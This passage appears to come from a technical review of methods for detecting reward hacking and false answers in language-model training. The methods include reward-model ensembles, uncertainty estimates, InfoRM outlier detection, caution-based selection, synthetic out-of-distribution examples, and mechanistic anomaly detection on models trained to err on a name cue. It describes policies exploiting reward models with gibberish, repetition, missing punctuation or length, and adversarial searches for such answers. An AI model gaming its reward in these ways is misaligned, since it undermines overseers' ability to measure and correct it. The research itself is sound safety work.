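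Information that helps detect false answers is sometimes in another model's representation. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) compared text similarity with classifiers trained on a language model's internal states. On 5,000 held-out cases, cosine similarity had an AUROC of 0.41 and the best classifier had 0.86. Because no classifier was trained on the text embeddings, the comparison does not show whether they lacked the information or gave it too little weight. The two methods also differ in that only the classifiers used labels.

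Detecting an unsupported answer is in one respect easier than detecting a false one, because the embedding only has to distinguish claims so that the detector can tell which ones raters have judged. It doesn't have to represent which city is Australia's capital or how often arthritis patients should take methotrexate. An embedding might contain the distinction between "once a day" and "once a week" and still rank them as near matches, until someone supplies examples or a rule that gives weight to the dosing interval.

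## Measurements of reward-model uncertainty on optimised answers

Reward scores might reveal a new claim that embedding distance misses. Disagreement among reward models trained on the same preference data is a sign of epistemic uncertainty. For example, if the data do not determine how the dosing interval affects approval, each model learns a different effect, and the scores for "once a day" vary.

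Researchers call such a group of models an ensemble, and usually measure its uncertainty by the standard deviation of the scores. If three models give an answer 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0, the mean is 2.0 and the standard deviation is 1.0. A cautious developer can subtract the standard deviation from the mean and give the answer a reward of 1.0 instead of 2.0 during training.

For this to work, the models' scores need a common zero, because the Bradley-Terry formula determines only the differences between scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, therefore added a small penalty that keeps the average of the two scores in each pair near zero. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty and warns that developers often overlook this problem.

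### Uncertainty in a linear reward model

A linear reward model is the simplest case for seeing what this uncertainty depends on. It multiplies each feature of an answer by a weight and adds up the results. The score is θᵀφ, where φ is the list of features and θ is the list of weights.

Assume that before training each weight follows a bell curve around zero with variance 1/λ. Its precision, which is one divided by the variance, is then λ. If a training example has the value φ for some feature, and the noise in its rating has a variance of 1, the example adds φ² to the precision of that feature's weight. For all the features together, the precisions form a matrix:

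A = Σ φφᵀ + λI

The sum runs over the training examples, and I is the identity matrix. Inverting A gives the remaining variances and covariances of the weights. The variance of a new answer's score is therefore φᵀA⁻¹φ, and its uncertainty is the square root:

u(x) = √(φᵀA⁻¹φ)

With 1,000 examples, λ = 1 and uncorrelated features, the squares of a feature with mean zero and variance 1 add up to about 1,000, so the precision of its weight is about 1,001. A unit change in that feature then contributes an uncertainty of 1/√1,001, or about 0.03. If the feature was zero in every example, the precision is 1 and the same change contributes an uncertainty of 1.

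*RewardUQ* builds its matrix from the differences between the two answers in each preference pair. Raters may have seen many weekly and daily instructions, but if both answers in each pair always gave the same interval, the difference in interval is always zero and the uncertainty about it stays at 1. To save computation, the method also leaves out a factor of p(1 − p) for each pair, where p is the predicted preference. That factor is at most 0.25, so including it would raise 0.03 to at least 0.06 and leave the 1 unchanged.

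An unfamiliar feature can stand out even among many familiar ones. If two answers differ by about one unit in each of 300 well-covered features, the squared uncertainty about the difference in their scores is around 0.30. Adding a change in dosing interval that appeared in no rated pair raises it to 1.30. In the earlier calculation with 300 directions, the wrong dose was hard to detect because acceptable answers also varied along the dosing direction.

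Because the formula contains no ratings, it measures whether raters compared answers that differed in a feature, not whether they judged those answers correctly. It also covers only features that the model represents. If "weekly" and "daily" have the same φ, they have the same uncertainty, however little the raters knew about either.

An ensemble can approximate this calculation if its members start with random weights and training keeps each weight near its starting value unless the data move it. *RewardUQ* adds a penalty to do this. Suppose two models start with weights of 0.8 and −0.5 for the dosing interval. If no training pair differs in the interval, the weights stay 1.3 apart. With 1,000 informative examples and squared-error training, this difference shrinks to about 0.001. If both models had started at zero, they would agree in both cases.

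*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes an ensemble similar to the linear one. It adds ten scoring layers, each with 2,048 weights, to one language model with two billion parameters and trains only those layers. The ten layers were trained on the same data but gave different scores to the same benchmark answers. The paper interprets this as evidence of meaningful variation in the learned preferences, although layers that started from random weights and were trained too little would also give different scores. All ten layers take the same embedding as input, so none could give different scores to two answers with identical embeddings.

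### Disagreement grows as training proceeds

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how disagreement between reward models changes when a language model optimises its answers for reward. They trained five small language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and turned each into five reward models per task, giving 25 reward models per size for each task. The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary held-out preference data, with standard deviations below one percentage point.

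The reward models were similarly accurate on rated answers, but their scores differed much more on optimised ones. Given 16 answers to the same prompt, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different best answers more than half the time. During reinforcement learning, the models' rankings of new answers also became less correlated, especially when the team let the language model move far from its starting point.

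Averaging the reward models helped, and it helped more when they were pretrained separately. For Reddit posts, the team selected the best of many summaries and compared it with an ordinary one. The selected summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five models that shared their pretraining, and 90% with five pretrained separately. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of their mistakes.

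These results show that optimisation affects disagreement, but not which changes in the answers caused the effect. New wording and new claims could both have contributed.

### Closer answers with higher disagreement

In June 2026, *Pessimism's Paradox* reported a case in which distance and disagreement moved in opposite directions. The researchers trained three versions of Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters, directly on preference data from UltraFeedback, a collection of general chat answers. They used a setting that controls how closely the model stays to its original behaviour. They then trained each version further on school mathematics problems, rewarding it with the average score of three smaller reward models, and checked how often its answers were correct.

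They measured an answer's distance inside one of the reward models by its cosine similarity to the average of a sample of UltraFeedback answers. The "cumulative gap" in the table is their measure of reward hacking.

| Setting | Distance from rated answers | Mean disagreement | Cumulative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least conservative | about 0.175 | 1.80 | 31.1 |
| Middle | between the other two | 2.03 | 43.0 |
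| Most conservative | about 0.163 | 2.09 | 145.8 |

If we take these results at face value, the most conservative model wrote the most familiar-looking answers, yet the reward models disagreed most about those answers and reward hacking was worst. Disagreement would therefore have ranked the three models correctly by reward hacking, but a distance detector would not.

The evidence for this is weak. The paper reports a perfect rank correlation between conservatism and the cumulative gap, with p < 0.05 in one place and p = 0.0000 in another. But no rank test on three conditions can reach p < 0.05. Three conditions have only six possible orders, so if all were equally likely, a perfect increase would happen by chance one time in six, and a perfect increase or decrease one time in three.

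The paper also contradicts itself about distance. Its results section reports that the conservative model's answers were closer to the reward model's training data, but its introduction and conclusion attribute the hacking to their being further away. Its algorithm measures distance before the mathematics training, whereas the disagreement figures appear among the results of that training, so the two columns may describe different answers.

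The cumulative gap is a doubtful measure too. At each step, the researchers divided the average reward by its starting value, did the same for accuracy, and subtracted the second ratio from the first. They added up only the positive gaps, although most were negative, meaning that reward had lagged behind accuracy. For the least conservative model, the gap fell as low as −3 million. A plausible explanation is that this model got no answers right at the first measurement, so the formula divided later accuracy by a tiny constant, about 0.00000012, included to prevent division by zero.

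Under the linear formula, the reported pattern is possible because an answer can be close to the average in most features and still differ in one that the ratings gave little information about. Confirming that this happened here would require repeated runs, more settings, and both measurements on the same answers.

### Searching for answers that divide the models

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used disagreement to find bad answers deliberately. They trained a language model to write answers that a target reward model scores above the average ordinary answer while a second reward model scores them very low. For answers that pass the first test, the training reward is

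target's score − λ × second model's score

The team tried values of λ from 8 to 12. With λ = 10, an answer that scores 1.0 on one model and −2.0 on the other gets 21, while one that scores 1.0 and 0.9 gets −8. The large multiplier steers the search away from good answers that both models rate well but to different degrees.

The search succeeded against three leading reward models of the time. For each model, human judges compared about 50 of the answers the search found with ordinary answers that the model had scored lower. They judged the new answer worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases. One model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

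The team then added about 1,000 of these answers to the preference data, each paired with an ordinary answer labelled as better, and retrained the reward model. Reinforcement learning against the new model improved answers for two to three times as many steps before reward hacking began. After two rounds, the search no longer found successful attacks. The process took three times as much computing as ordinary training, and adding more than about 1,000 examples made the results worse, perhaps because the examples were so alike.

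The team assumed that an answer with a high score and extreme disagreement was bad, so nobody had to label the new pairs. This assumption is safe for gibberish, but applying it to a correct answer about an unfamiliar drug would teach the reward model to reject the answer merely because it was new.

Disagreement also predicted the quality of ordinary answers poorly. Its correlation with a stronger reward model's score was −0.05 on ordinary answers and −0.70 on answers from the search. The paper uses one symbol for both the spread of the scores and the search objective, so these figures could describe either. The search also selects for low scores from the second model, which would strengthen the correlation if that model's scores track quality reasonably well.

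Missing punctuation and gibberish are easy to spot, so a detector of odd wording might catch them without an ensemble of reward models. The experiment does not test whether disagreement would rise for a fluent answer with one false claim. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss any answer that all the reward models score too highly.

### Reward models that estimate their own uncertainty

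Some reward models output a range of plausible scores instead of a single number. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to predict the mean and spread of scores for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. The spread is meant to capture variation in people's preferences, and disagreement among three such models is meant to capture missing knowledge.

To test whether uncertainty rises on unfamiliar material, the team used arithmetic as a substitute for out-of-distribution material, because language models of the time were bad at it. They wrote that it is hard to say exactly what is out of distribution for a language model. Uncertainty was much higher on the arithmetic. This could reflect difficulty as much as novelty, since a model may have seen a great deal of arithmetic and still be bad at it.

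The uncertainty estimates were still useful in training. Without them, a language model trained with reinforcement learning beat its starting version in 60.2% of comparisons, as judged by GPT-4. Penalising answers whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold raised the win rate. The loosest of the three thresholds worked best, because the stricter ones left too few acceptable answers to learn from.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, compared the average uncertainty of a probabilistic reward model, PURM, with that of an ensemble of five ordinary reward models on English chat, mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese. PURM was more uncertain on the other four than on English chat, while the ensemble was about equally uncertain on all five. The other four differ from English chat in topic or language. A detector that responded to these differences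 would flag a correct Japanese answer about methotrexate, and the test does not show whether it would also flag an incorrect answer in English.

PURM also has a weakness on optimised answers, because it treats an answer that scores far above all the others as certain. It measures uncertainty by how much an answer's range of scores overlaps with the ranges of other answers. For two ranges with a standard deviation of 1, the overlap is 1.0 when their means are equal and 0.14 when the means are four points apart. The translation detector that LeVine and colleagues tested has a similar flaw. PURM nevertheless delayed reward hacking in its developers' own training runs.

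In another test, the team reversed a growing share of the preferences in the training data, as if raters were making the same mistake. PURM's uncertainty rose until half of the preferences were reversed, then fell as the reversed ones became the majority. By the end, the model predicted the opposite of the original preferences with low uncertainty.

### Which design choices matter

Most of these studies test their own method against a few alternatives. *RewardUQ* compared four methods under the same conditions: an ensemble of small scoring networks on a fixed language model, an ensemble that adapts all the language model's layers, a method that randomly switches off parts of one model, and the linear method derived above. The researchers trained them on three preference datasets, starting from language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

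The main score rises with confident correct rankings and falls with confident wrong ones. A ranking counts as confident if the ranges of the two answers do not overlap. For example, 2.0 ± 0.4 and 1.0 ± 0.4 give a confident ranking, but 2.0 ± 0.6 and 1.0 ± 0.6 do not.

The linear method did best in most settings but lost to the ensemble of small networks on UltraFeedback. The size of the model and its prior training mattered more than the choice of method. Both methods that use a fixed embedding improved greatly when the embedding came from a Skywork-Reward-V2 model. When it came from a general language model, they did worse than the methods that adjust the model itself. This fits the linear formula, because the uncertainty can reflect only differences that the fixed embedding captures. Gains diminished as models got larger, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

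The comparison used ordinary benchmark answers. The researchers left out reinforcement learning so that they could study the uncertainty estimates separately. A method that does well in this comparison could still fail on answers that a language model has optimised to score highly.

### Errors that every model shares

In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues found failures of this kind in the outputs of language models they had trained. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were lists, but after reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of the model's answers were. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. When the reward was for factual consistency, news summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes errors less likely but also makes the summaries less useful.

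The ensembles did not prevent these changes because their members agreed on them. Eisenstein and colleagues write that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close decisions but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. Novelty detection would not necessarily catch the lists either, because any single list resembles 8% of the rated answers and the shift is visible only across many answers.

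*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) later strengthened this result by proving that an ensemble of unbiased reward models can reduce reward hacking, but that training against an ensemble with a shared bias produces the language model that best satisfies the biased average. Adding members with the same bias does not change the resulting model.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that scores alone cannot reveal a bias that the models share. Suppose three models score an answer 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1. Its true quality may be 2.0, with errors of −0.1, 0 and 0.1, or it may be −1.0, with errors of 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1. The scores and the disagreement between models are the same in both cases, so any rule based on them must treat the two cases alike. Only outside evidence, such as a pharmacist's judgement or an automatic check, can distinguish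 them.

They also calculate how much correlated errors reduce the value of extra models. If J models have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth as much as this number of independent models:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

In one test, four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to no more than 1.8 independent ones. The four models may really be equivalent to somewhat more than 1.5, because the researchers estimated errors by comparison with another reward model, whose mistakes look like errors shared by all four.

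Penalising disagreement made almost no difference in another of their tests. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and at least one answer was correct for 44 of the problems. The best single reward model picked a correct answer for 9 problems, the average of five models for 12, and the average with a penalty for disagreement for 13. The numbers are too small to rank these methods, but all three failed to pick a correct answer for most of the 44 problems that had one.

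Ensembles of image classifiers have the same limit. In *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) trained five classifiers on pictures of animals and vehicles and tested them on a mixture of pictures that included house numbers. The classifiers did not disagree systematically more about the house numbers than about familiar pictures. The researchers conclude that an ensemble measures disagreement among the hypotheses its members represent, and cannot measure ignorance of a hypothesis that none of them represents.

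### When disagreement can flag the wrong dose

The linear formula allows a comparison of distance and disagreement on the methotrexate example. The table shows the uncertainty about the difference in score between an approved weekly answer and several altered versions of it, assuming 1,000 rated pairs, λ = 1 and uncorrelated features. Changing the dose alters one feature by one unit, as does switching to verse, while ordinary rewording alters 100 features.

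| Change to the answer | Distance | Uncertainty | Needs flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dose, ordinary rewording | 10 | 0.32 | No |
| Same dose in verse, which no rated answer used | 1 | 1 | No |
| Wrong dose, and no rated pair differed in dose | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Wrong dose, and raters often preferred the correct one | 1 | 0.03 | No, the score is already low |
| Wrong dose, and raters often preferred the wrong one | 1 | 0.03 | Yes |
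| Wrong dose, but the model does not represent dose | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Disagreement works better than distance in the first and third rows because it flags the untested dose before the harmless rewording, whereas a distance detector does the reverse. This holds only if the model represents the dosing interval, raters have not compared different intervals, and the ensemble's members extrapolate differently. The third condition is the least likely to hold in practice, because reward models often share a pretrained language model or learn from similar data.

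The verse row shows that disagreement responds to anything the ratings did not settle, including a style that should not matter, so it does not specifically identify semantic novelty. Both measures miss the wrong dose in the last two rows, because the raters were mistaken or the model cannot distinguish between the doses.

The experiments so far do not show how often real reward models fall into each row. They measured disagreement on gibberish, arithmetic, other languages and whole training runs, but none changed one claim while keeping the wording fixed. A developer could run such a test with little effort. An ensemble would score matched answers that differ only in having "once a week" or "once a day", and the developer would check whether its members disagree more about that difference than about the difference between two faithful paraphrases.

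## Trials of detectors that measure novelty in features tied to evaluation

In the earlier calculation with 300 directions, measuring the dosing direction alone caught far more wrong doses than measuring distance over all 300. A detector would therefore do much better if it measured only the features that ought to change a rating, and it would stop flagging correct advice written in verse. Those features are hard to find. Researchers have tried to identify them from raters' preferences, the internal features of a trained reward model, descriptions of the answers they want to catch, and the activity inside the language model that writes the answer.

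### Keeping only what predicts preferences

An information bottleneck is a training method that makes a network base its prediction on a compressed summary of its input. Training favours summaries that predict the label and penalises any other information in them. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, used this method to build a reward model, InfoRM. Its training tries to maximise

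I(S; Y) − β × I(X; S | Y)

Here X is the pair of answers, S is the summary and Y is the rater's choice. I(S; Y) measures how much the summary reveals about the choice. I(X; S | Y) measures how much the summary reveals about the answers once the choice is known, and β sets the penalty on this extra information.

Nobody can compute these quantities directly for long texts, so the team uses an approximation. For each number in the summary, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, then draws the number at random from that bell curve. A small second network turns the summary into a score, and the usual Bradley-Terry penalty applies to the scores. Each number in the summary also adds a penalty, which for a standard reference curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is

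β × ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A number with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every answer is pure noise and adds no penalty. Suppose one number instead records the dosing interval, with μ = 2 for "weekly", μ = −2 for "daily" and σ = 0.5 for both. The two bell curves barely overlap, so the summary preserves the distinction. The penalty is then 2.32β for each answer, or 0.46 for a pair if β is 0.1. A reward model that gives every pair a 50% chance has a Bradley-Terry penalty of 0.69, so recording the interval this sharply is worthwhile only if it greatly improves the prediction of raters' choices.

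### A share of outliers as an alarm

InfoRM's detector measures Mahalanobis distance between summaries, using answers from the language model before reinforcement learning as its reference set. "Familiar" therefore means typical of the earlier model, whether or not a rater ever judged anything similar. If the earlier model often recommended daily methotrexate for arthritis, the detector would count that advice as familiar.

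The detector decides whether to flag an answer by calculating a p-value, the probability that an ordinary answer would be at least as far from the centre. If the reference summaries follow a bell curve in every direction, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution. For a summary of two numbers, the p-value of an answer at distance D is e^(−D²/2). In the earlier two-dimensional example, the point one unit from the centre has a p-value of 0.61, and the point four units away has a p-value of 0.0003. With a threshold of 0.01, the detector flags only the second point.

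Miao and colleagues monitor a whole training run by the share of answers that the detector flags, which they call the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability. If 60 of 1,000 answers have p-values below 0.01, the share is 6%, compared with 1% for ordinary answers. The 1% figure holds only if the bell curve fits the ordinary answers. The researchers improve the fit by discarding reference answers far from the centre, but this also shrinks the measured spread, so the detector may flag more than 1% of ordinary answers. A developer could check the actual rate on fresh answers from the earlier model.

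The team tested InfoRM with four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 labelled an answer as reward hacking if it was too cautious, off target, or verbose and repetitive. In InfoRM's summaries, the labelled answers lay far from the reference set, while other answers written after reinforcement learning stayed close to it. When the team trained a language model against an ordinary reward model, the share of outliers stayed low at first and then rose sharply. In the ordinary reward model's features, outliers did not reliably correspond to reward hacking. In InfoRM's summaries, Mahalanobis distance separated the groups much more clearly than Euclidean or cosine distance did.

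The distance also works as a penalty during training. Developers usually keep a language model close to its earlier behaviour by penalising changes in the probability of each token, which discourages new wording as well as new content. Miao and colleagues instead lowered the reward in proportion to the distance between summaries. With Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 rated the resulting answers better than those from the token penalty in 57% of comparisons on helpfulness prompts, and worse in 13%. On prompts about harmful requests, the figures were 30% and 24%. This suggests that InfoRM's summaries ignore at least some surface novelty.

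None of GPT-4's three criteria covers a short, fluent answer with the wrong dose, so these experiments do not test whether the detector would flag one. The closest evidence is InfoRM's accuracy as a reward model, where it scored 0.4 to 1.2 points higher than ordinary reward models on RM-Bench and 0.6 to 6.2 points higher on TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. Its best TruthfulQA score was 54.5%. This evidence is indirect, because a reward model can rank a true answer above a false one without the false one being an outlier.

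### A property that raters never compared

The bottleneck keeps a property only if it helps to predict raters' choices. Suppose some rated answers give weekly instructions and others give daily ones, but the two answers in each pair always give the same interval. The interval then never helps to predict a choice, and recording it adds a penalty, so at the optimum the network records nothing about it. "Weekly" and "daily" get the same summary, so the detector gives them the same distance.

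The linear reward model would stay uncertain about the interval in this case. But the bottleneck cannot distinguish a property that raters compared and did not care about from one they never compared, because neither helps predict their choices. A safeguard should ignore the first property and respond to the second.

If none of the rated answers mentions a daily dose for arthritis, the result is harder to predict. The penalty applies only to training answers, so it never acted on an answer that gives a daily dose. The network might place that answer's summary far from the others or right beside the summary of the weekly answer. Actual training also stops short of the optimum, so some trace of an unhelpful property may remain in the summaries. In either case the detector might flag the wrong dose, but the objective doesn't train it to do so.

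A bottleneck can also keep a property that should not count toward the reward. Raters tend to choose longer answers, and recording length takes little information, so the objective favors keeping it. Miao and colleagues argue that detail, not sheer length, is relevant to preferences, but the preference data do not distinguish the two. Even so, language models trained against InfoRM wrote much shorter answers than those trained against an ordinary reward model, so the method reduced length bias more than its objective guarantees.

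### Predicting a reward model's features

A developer can use the features of an existing reward model without retraining it. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) did this in *From Curiosity to Caution* for best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger N produces more good answers, but also more bad answers that the reward model overrates.

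The method, called caution, first runs a set of ordinary answers through the reward model and records the activations, or internal numerical signals, at its tenth layer. A smaller network then learns to predict these activations from the same text. It should predict them well for answers like those it trained on and badly for others. Researchers originally used this kind of prediction error to reward game-playing agents for exploring unfamiliar places. Caution instead subtracts the error from the reward.

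For example, suppose one answer has a reward of 2.0 and a prediction error of 3.0, and another has a reward of 0.5 and an error of −0.5. Both quantities are on a scale where the average is zero, so an error can be negative. With equal weights, subtracting the error from the reward gives −1.0 for the first answer and 1.0 for the second, so the second is chosen under caution.

The reference set contains up to 5,000 answers that Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, wrote to training questions from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Yu and colleagues use these answers as a stand-in for the reward model's training data. Nobody rated the answers, and some are wrong, so a mistake that the language model often makes can count as familiar.

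The table shows how often the chosen answer was correct when the language model wrote 512 candidate answers for each GSM8K test question. For comparison, the team repeated the experiment with activations from a randomly initialised network.

| Weight on the penalty | Reward-model features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reward alone) | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| 0.4 | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| 0.8 | 81.0% | 74.9% |
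| 1 (penalty alone) | 79.8% | 72.9% |

With the reward alone, accuracy reached 78.9% and then fell to 71.2% as the number of candidates grew. Ignoring the reward and choosing the most familiar answer beat 71.2% by 8.6 points with reward-model features, but by only 1.7 points with random features. Yu and colleagues conclude that the features need to have some meaning for the task.

The size of the predicting network also affects accuracy. Networks with the reward model's full architecture predicted its activations better than simplified ones, with errors of 0.127 against 0.242 to 0.281. But using them to select answers gave lower accuracy, at 78.4% and 80.2% against 81.3% to 82.2%, probably because they also learned to predict the features of unfamiliar answers. What counts as novel under caution therefore depends partly on which features a small network predicts poorly.

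The team also proves that caution helps under strong assumptions. The proof assumes that the reward model judges every relevant feature correctly but also responds to irrelevant ones, and that the predicting network trains on answers that vary only in relevant features. If both kinds of feature contribute equally to the spread of rewards, choosing by reward alone achieves 1/√2, or about 71%, of the best available quality on average. With caution, this share approaches 100% as the number of candidates grows. The theorem also assumes that unfamiliar features never affect quality. This may be reasonable for verse but not for a new dosing interval, and the penalty would lower the score for both.

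### Answers without a final marker

The prompts included an instruction to put the final number at the end, after a row of hash signs. This instruction makes it hard to tell whether caution rejected wrong reasoning or just wrong formatting.

In one example, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The task is to find the difference between Raymond's amount and David's, which is 100 pounds. One answer halved David's amount instead of Sarah's and got 50. The reward model ranked this answer first out of 1,000, and caution moved it down to 996th.

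The error is subtle, a single wrong substitution in an otherwise sound explanation. But the answer also lacked the hash signs, which Yu and colleagues think is probably why caution penalised it. The rejected answers in two further examples from the paper also lacked the hash signs. One miscalculated three months of interest and the other miscounted birds. In all three examples, the answer that caution ranked higher was correct and had the hash signs.

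Results on harder questions also suggest that formatting mattered. On BigBench-Hard, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, choosing from 512 candidates by reward alone gave an accuracy of 1.7%, while choosing by the penalty alone gave 22.1%. Many of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so random guessing would score much higher than 1.7%. Most of the responses chosen by reward probably failed because they did not give a final answer in the expected form. If so, much of caution's improvement came from choosing responses that were correctly formatted.

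Formatting matters when a program has to read the answer, so this is a benefit, but it is still a response to surface novelty. A test of semantic novelty would use only candidates with the marker and check whether the penalty still favoured the correct ones.

### Writing the unwanted answers first

A developer can supply examples of the alternatives that matter, which cannot be identified from familiar answers alone. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) had the language model Llama 3 70B write the examples. To get novel texts close to the familiar ones, they included some familiar texts in the prompt as a guide. For texts from a different field, the model first wrote a few samples, which were then used to guide the rest. The team filtered out repetitive and poor examples, trained a classifier to separate familiar texts from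 generated ones, and tested it on real novel texts.

The table gives some of the results. The last two columns show the share of novel texts that the detector missed when its threshold was set to flag 5% of familiar ones.

| Familiar texts | Novel texts | AUROC, generated examples | Missed, generated examples | Missed, real examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online comments | Mathematics problems | 1.000 | 0% | 0% |
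| Online comments | Film reviews | 0.977 | 10% | 0.1% |
| Answers about unethical behaviour | Answers about sex, drugs and weapons | 0.846 | 56% | 22% |
| Answers about unethical behaviour | Answers with hate speech and discrimination | 0.744 | 66% | 51% |

Mathematics problems look nothing like online comments, so detecting them is easy. The tests in the last two rows are harder because all the texts are chatbot conversations about harmful subjects. Generated examples still helped a lot there. On the hate speech test, four standard detectors given no examples of novel text had AUROCs of 0.475 to 0.590. Real examples worked better than generated ones, but even with them the detector missed half of the hate speech.

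The team also applied the method to an actual reward model, which ranked answers correctly 98% of the time on chat questions and 58% of the time on mathematics and code. They left the reward model unchanged and trained one extra layer on its features to tell the two kinds of question apart. This layer was right 94.8% of the time with generated examples and 95.2% with real ones.

Topic is a surface feature, but it can be useful when the reward model's accuracy depends strongly on it. The reward model would make 20 errors in 1,000 chat pairs and 420 in 1,000 mathematics and code pairs. A perfect topic detector would flag 95% of these errors, along with 37% of the correct rankings. Its AUROC for finding errors would be 0.79, compared with 0.54 for a perfect detector of translation. However, the topic detector cannot identify which mathematics answers the reward model ranked wrongly, and the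 experiment did not include false answers that resemble true ones.

The generated examples also have to cover the right kinds of novel input. A detector trained only on generated hate speech had a miss rate on mathematics problems 41 percentage points higher than one trained on real hate speech. Adding generated mathematics problems to its training removed nearly all of this difference. The detector then also caught every code problem, although it had not been trained on code. Generated examples can therefore help with some kinds of novelty that the developer did not list, but code is a technical subject like mathematics.

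For medical advice, a developer could ask a language model to rewrite rated answers with the wrong dosing interval. This amounts to specifying the background distribution that made the likelihood ratio work in the earlier example, where half of the doses are wrong. If all the wrong answers said "daily", the detector might learn to flag that word and reject correct advice to cancer patients. Generated errors may also share traces that real errors lack, as Marín warned about text written to be false. A detector trained on wrong intervals might still miss a wrong number of tablets.

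### Unusual processing behind ordinary text

Mechanistic anomaly detectors examine the activity inside the language model that wrote the answer. They learn what that activity looks like when the model gives answers that people have verified, then flag answers produced with unusual activity. In principle, this could expose a false answer whose wording is ordinary.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic mistakes on cue. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it mentioned Bob. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so he calls 24 + 13 = 47 true. In another task, Bob decides whether one sentence contradicts another by looking for words such as "not" and "never". The model's answer is always one of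 two ordinary options, such as "True" or "False".

The reference set was the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt. At every layer of the model, the team trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the activations whether a statement is true. For each question, they combined the probes' outputs into a list and measured its Mahalanobis distance from the lists in the reference set. The detector then had to distinguish Bob's answers from Alice's on the hardest quarter of the questions. The best versions had an average AUROC of 0.95.

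Bob's name never appeared in the reference set, so a detector could succeed by flagging the name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, addressed this by using 16 names for people like Alice and 16 for people like Bob, and testing on names from both groups that were absent from the reference set. With one language model, Mistral 7B, and a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, the change made detection no easier on every task except one, and often much harder.

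The table's 2023 column gives results for one of the best detectors, averaged over several language models. The 2025 columns give averages over many detectors, so the changed names explain only part of the difference between the two studies.

| Task | AUROC, Mallen and colleagues | AUROC, Mistral 7B, Johnston and colleagues | AUROC, Llama 3.1 8B, Johnston and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
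| Multiplication | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Squaring | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Whether a sentence implies or contradicts another | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Whether a city has over 30,000 people | not tested | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Whether a review is positive | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

Detection worked well on arithmetic and unevenly elsewhere. Some of the failures came from the model's training or the data rather than the detectors. Llama 3.1 8B did not properly learn Bob's mistakes in the sentence, hemisphere and science tasks, so there was little unusual behaviour to detect. In the science task, nearly all the correct answers were "true" for the easy questions and "false" for the hard ones, an extreme shift the researchers had not intended. But Llama did learn Bob's mistakes about reviews and city populations,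 and the average detector still did no better than guessing.

### False answers or unfamiliar prompts

In the 2025 experiments, Mahalanobis distance did slightly worse on questions where Bob and Alice disagreed than on questions where they agreed. Its AUROC was 0.79 compared with 0.83 for Mistral, and 0.71 compared with 0.75 for Llama. A detector of false answers should do better where they disagree, because Bob's faulty rules sometimes give the right answer, and he then agrees with Alice. The detector seems to respond to signs that the model is answering as Bob, whether or not the answer is wrong.

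Flagging a right answer that came from a bad rule can be useful, because the rule will fail on another question. But some detectors may not have responded to the rule either. Mistral barely learned Bob's mistakes in modular addition, where sums wrap around as on a clock. The average detector still distinguished Bob's prompts from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.88, so it was probably responding to something in the prompts.

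Johnston and colleagues also tried attribution, which estimates how much the model's preference between its two possible answers would change if a part of the network behaved differently. On average, attribution did worse than using the activations directly for Llama and about the same for Mistral, but it sometimes succeeded where the activations failed. On Mistral's sentence task, a detector that compares each case with its nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 0.51 with activations and 0.96 with attribution. On film and product reviews, it had 0.66 with activations and 0.43 with attribution, so no single choice of features worked on every task.

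Detectors improved when they could also use unlabelled test examples. The best average AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.94 for Mistral and from 0.76 to 0.79 for Llama. The unlabelled examples show which kinds of unusual activity actually occur, which a detector cannot learn from familiar examples alone. A service could collect such examples over time, but this would not help it catch the first dangerous answer.

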